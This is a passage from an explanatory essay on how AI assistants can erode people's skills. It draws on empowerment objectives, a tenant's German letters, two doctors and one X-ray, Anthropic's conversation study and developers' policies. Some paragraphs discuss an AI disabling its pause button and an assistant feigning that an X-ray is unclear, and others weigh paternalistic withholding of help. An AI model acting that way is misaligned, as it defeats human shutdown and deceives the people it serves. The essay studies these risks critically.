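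Heitzig and Potham recognise that their objective may not prevent dependence by itself. They suggest having the robot plan as if its chance of breaking down at each step were greater than one minus its discount factor. For the tenant's assistant, that means a chance above 5%, about ten times the threshold. With this addition and a model of forgetting, the assistant would protect her German even if its actual chance of breaking down were far lower.

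A designer could instead add goals that specify who does the work, such as "a firm letter that she wrote herself". With two such goals, one for each kind of letter, $X$ is 2.13 if the assistant writes on request and she has lost her German. If it never writes and she stays skilled, $X$ is 2.56, so practice scores higher even with an assistant that will never leave. But this result depends on which goals the designer lists, and Heitzig and Potham warn that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the measure.

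Dependence also affects whether people can switch the robot off. In one of the 2026 paper's examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves its pause button working only if it expects her to press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps. By the paper's approximation, doubling the 10-bit gap to 20 would roughly halve that limit. If she lost skills, she could do less alone and the gap would widen, so a robot that let her become dependent would have more reason to disable the button.

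### What it takes to protect competence

An assistant's objective protects a person's competence only if it depends on what she can do unaided. Wang and colleagues' "value of independence" rewards the coach only for what the person can do unaided. The objective of the tenant's assistant can also depend on her unaided ability if it includes rounds in which the assistant might be gone, or goals she can reach only by doing the work herself. Without any of these, the objective gives the same value to her being able to ask for a letter as to her being able to write one.

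The objective also has to cover a long enough period. If someone forgets her German within a month and the assistant has a 5% chance of leaving after each letter, practice is the better plan only when the discount factor is above about 0.66. If forgetting took a year, an assistant that planned a week ahead would count no loss of skill from writing every letter. Empower's objective covers only the influence of the next token, which is much too short a period to include the loss of a skill.

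Finally, the assistant's model has to include the effect of its own actions on her skill. An assistant might plan for the tenant's whole life and give full weight to the letters she will write after it has gone, but assume that she will always score 0.8 alone. It would then calculate that writing her letters now would not make her later ones worse, so it would write all of them. It could discover the mistake by having her write one alone from time to time, like the solo laps with Wang and colleagues' coach.

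## When should a helper let a skill go?

A designer who wants an assistant to protect people's skills has to decide which ones. The tenant could learn to repair her own boiler, do her taxes on paper and find her way across town without a phone, as well as write letters in German. An assistant that made her practise all of these would take up her evenings, and she would probably replace it.

### What practice costs

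The earlier calculations for the tenant counted worse letters as the only downside of practice and left out her time. Suppose a letter takes her two hours, whether or not she is skilled, and she could otherwise spend those hours on something worth 0.1 to her, on the scale where a perfect letter is worth 1. She then loses 0.25 a month by practicing, up from 0.15, and the chance of withdrawal needed to justify practice rises from 2.0% to 3.3%. If she could spend the time studying for a qualification worth 0.4 a month to her, the required chance rises to 7.2%.

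People also hire help because they don't want to learn the skill themselves. They don't expect a caretaker to teach them plumbing before fixing the boiler, and a translator who answered every request with a grammar exercise would lose clients.

The best argument for letting a skill go is that the person can use the freed attention to build another. Most of the experiments on AI help tested only the skill that the help replaced, so they couldn't have detected such a gain. But this argument holds only if the help frees time and the person uses it well. The programmers who learned less about Trio with an assistant weren't significantly faster at the tasks, so they gained little time for learning anything else.

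### Losses that are hard to notice or undo

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in *Who's in Charge?* They don't consider someone disempowered for losing the ability to navigate by the stars after gaining GPS. By their definition, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values, or to act on those values.

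This helps separate the parts of a skill. The tenant can forget her case endings without being disempowered in this sense. But if she can no longer tell that a sentence is rude, she may send a letter she would never have chosen to send. To prevent that, she needs to read German well, which is usually easier than writing it. Her assistant could let her writing skills fade and still protect her ability to read.

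The definition covers only how well a person handles the situation she is in, so it leaves out the value of keeping a skill as a fallback. A sailor whose GPS fails may know exactly what has happened and what she wants, and still be unable to find the harbour. A designer would have to count the fallback value separately.

The assistant can also set the tenant back further by letting her lose a skill she needs than by having her practise one she doesn't. She may have to spend months relearning a lost skill, whereas unneeded practice takes a few hours and she can stop at any time. When the assistant is unsure, this difference favours some practice, at least for skills that a little practice can maintain. It doesn't justify practising every skill, because the hours add up.

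People can't object to a loss they haven't noticed, and the pupils in the Turkish classes didn't notice that they had learned less. People also need some skills in order to change their minds later. Someone who has stopped cooking is reminded of it by good meals and can take it up again, but someone who has stopped weighing evidence may never discover that this was a mistake, particularly if she relies on the assistant to tell her. So the skills people use to evaluate an assistant, or to reconsider how much they rely on it, deserve more protection than most others.

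### Two doctors and one X-ray

Suppose two doctors each upload the same chest X-ray and ask an assistant what it shows. One doctor qualified last year, and the other has been reading chest X-rays for 20 years. The assistant detects a small collapsed lung. How it should respond depends on whose judgement counts.

If the assistant goes only by the request, it gives both doctors the answer. This is fast, and the assistant doesn't have to guess at their deeper wishes. But it ignores that identical messages can mean different things. The junior doctor may be asking because it is three in the morning and she is tired, even though she went into training to be able to do this herself.

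If the assistant goes by what each doctor would endorse on reflection, the answers differ between them. On a calm day, the junior would probably choose to write down her own reading before she saw the assistant's. The expert would more likely want an immediate second opinion, though he might decide to read some X-rays unaided each week if he thought his skill could decline. If the patient is struggling to breathe, both would want the answer at once. The standard is attractive, but the assistant has to apply it with very little information. It is also easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to overrule a person can claim she would agree if she thought about it.

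The hospital knows who is in training and can set a rule for everyone, so it doesn't have to guess. But its interests differ from the doctors'. If the junior moves to another hospital in six months, this one has slower shifts while she practices and gets little of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' firm even had a reason to hold skill down, because skilled workers cost more. The hospital may also want the expert to practice more than he wants to, because everyone will call him when the software fails.

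The patients depend on both doctors, and tonight's patient has different interests from future ones. Suppose the junior misses a collapsed lung 10% of the time without the assistant and 2% of the time with it. Withholding the answer to teach her raises tonight's patient's risk of a miss by 8 percentage points. If the lesson lowers her miss rate by 0.1 percentage points for the next 200 such patients she sees without help, it prevents 0.2 misses on average and causes 0.08, so there are fewer misses overall. But tonight's patient would bear all the added risk for the benefit of strangers, without having been asked.

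Much of this conflict goes away if the junior records her reading first and sees the assistant's a minute later. She gets practice and a correction, and the patient still benefits from the assistant. She may still defend a wrong reading or abandon a right one. When even a minute matters, the assistant should answer immediately and give her a similar X-ray to read the next day.

The assistant should normally follow the expert's request, and any practice the hospital needs from him can happen in separate sessions. The junior's request deserves less weight on its own, because practice serves both her longer-term aims and her future patients. The assistant can't tell from the message which of them is asking, so someone has to tell it.

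### Holding back openly

An assistant could also get the junior to practise by pretending that the X-ray is unclear. She would then read it herself, but she would also form a false belief about the assistant, and might trust it too little the next time, when it could have caught something she missed. If she found out, she could no longer tell when it was really unsure and when it was pretending so that she would practise.

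Alternatively, the assistant could offer to give her its reading now or to compare it with hers after she has marked what she sees, and explain that waiting is better practice. This still influences her, particularly if waiting is the default. But she knows that help is available and why the assistant suggests waiting, and she can refuse.

If the assistant offers the junior the choice at three in the morning, she may choose short-sightedly, like the present-biased pilot in the earlier example, who turned down the hard session on the day but would have chosen it a week ahead. The assistant could instead ask her on Monday how to treat her requests that week, then follow her plan unless she marks a case as urgent. She could mark every case as urgent, but she would at least notice that she was abandoning her plan. If she says on Monday that she just wants answers, that is a much better reason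 to give them than a single tired request.

Too much help can also override a person's wishes. Many of the models that Sturgeon and colleagues tested gave the answer to students who had asked not to see it.

In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, the main author of the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says, "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic." This leaves open what an assistant should do when looking out for someone means giving her less than she asked for. Giving her less is easier to accept when the assistant is open about it, because she can then correct it if it has misjudged her.

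### Returning tasks to people

A chatbot has to work with whatever tasks people bring to it, whereas a system that distributes an organisation's work can decide which tasks go to AI agents and which go to people. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving such systems a developmental objective, so that they consider people's skills as well as today's output and return some tasks to people.

Their framework also describes features of tasks that could help a system choose which ones to return, including criticality (how serious a failure would be) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the result). Drafting an email, for example, is reversible, but sending it is not. The junior doctor could practise without risk to patients on last month's X-rays, for which the hospital already knows the diagnosis. But the skills most worth keeping as a fallback are often for critical, irreversible work done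 in a hurry, and practice on old cases may not fully prepare her for that.

When software returns a task to a person, it is also assigning them work. Tomašev and colleagues write that the way companies do this today neglects workers' welfare, and they cite research that links automated management in ride-hailing and logistics to stress, health risks and worse jobs. A hospital that returned one X-ray in ten to its doctors would have to count the practice as part of the job, because keeping the same hourly targets would make their shifts harder.

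The objective is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of it. Nobody has yet shown how many tasks such a system would need to hand back to people, whether this would keep them skilled, or whether employers would accept the slower output.

A person's working relationship with the assistant matters too. In aviation, a large gap in experience, or "authority gradient", can stop a junior from questioning a senior. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents that give each other instructions. If a similar gap opens between a junior doctor and a very capable assistant, she may do the returned tasks well and still be afraid to contradict the assistant on the others.

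### What people ask for in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence about whether people would later endorse what they ask for. They analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, using software that summarises conversations without revealing individual ones. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant.

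Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

One pattern resembles the tenant's letters, but with more at stake. Some users asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and it gave them the exact wording, the emojis and instructions on how long to wait before replying. They appeared to send the messages with little or no change, then came back for the next one. Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The assistant had done what they asked, but they rejected the result on reflection. The study can identify such cases only when users return to talk about them, so it can't show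 how common they are.

Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a conflict between what people like now and what serves them in the long run, but also that people may have a robust desire to defer. The topic may also explain part of this, since people may rate a conversation about their relationships differently from one about a spreadsheet.

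Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that companies use during training to predict which reply people would prefer. Their model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes chose the more disempowering one. So companies can't rely on training on ratings to discourage disempowering replies. Similarly, people's enjoyment in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment didn't indicate how much they learned.

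The share of moderate or severe cases in the feedback data appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but they say the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Sharma and McCain did the study as researchers at Anthropic, so they had access to data that outsiders don't have, but the company was also studying its own product.

The study provides little evidence about skill loss because it measures the potential for harm within single conversations, and the researchers couldn't see what users were able to do alone. By their definition, the tenant's monthly letter wouldn't count as disempowering if it expressed what she wanted to say, even if she forgot all her German in the process.

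### What developers' policies ask for

*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic's general-purpose models should behave, says Claude should avoid encouraging people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". Anthropic's example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in her interest.

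By this standard, Claude should write the tenant's letter unless she has mentioned wanting to learn German. The second exception could cover a gradual loss of skill, but Claude can infer almost nothing about that from a single request for a letter. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, but it leaves Claude to judge how to balance these.

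In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy and prefers to write most instructions as defaults that context can override, partly to avoid paternalism. It explains the need for defaults with the example of a request for code, which a model could answer with a detailed explanation or just with code that runs. If the programmer from the online shop mentioned that she was preparing for an exam, this could be enough to change the default. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* cover topics such as teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's limits, but don't mention skills or learning.

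Both companies give the business that builds a product more authority than the person who uses it. OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users'. Anthropic compares such a business to a fairly trusted employer, and Claude should generally follow its instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one. A hospital could tell the assistant to give trainees only hints, or to give everyone immediate answers, and that instruction would normally take priority over the junior's own request.

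The trainee might not be able to see that instruction. In an example from Anthropic, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, and Claude should tell a customer who asks about it that it can't discuss this. The customer learns that there is a limit but not why. Telling the trainee that there is a limit is better than pretending the X-ray is unclear, but it doesn't give her the explanation she would need to agree or object.

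Both companies admit that their models may not behave as described. Anthropic promises to be open about cases where they don't, for instance in the reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI has built tests of whether its models comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented these tests in March 2026.

Tests can check part of what the policies ask for. If a user says she wants to learn, a grader can check whether the reply gave the answer away, as in Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark. A test can also check whether a model follows a hospital's instruction to give hints. But a transcript doesn't show whether a user would, on reflection, endorse her reliance on the model, and a thumbs-up is poor evidence that she would.

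A company would have to follow people over time to check that standard. It could ask new users which skills they want to keep, test those skills without the assistant six months later, then show users the results and ask whether they would have wanted more practice. Asking at the start matters because people may stop wanting to keep a skill as they lose it.
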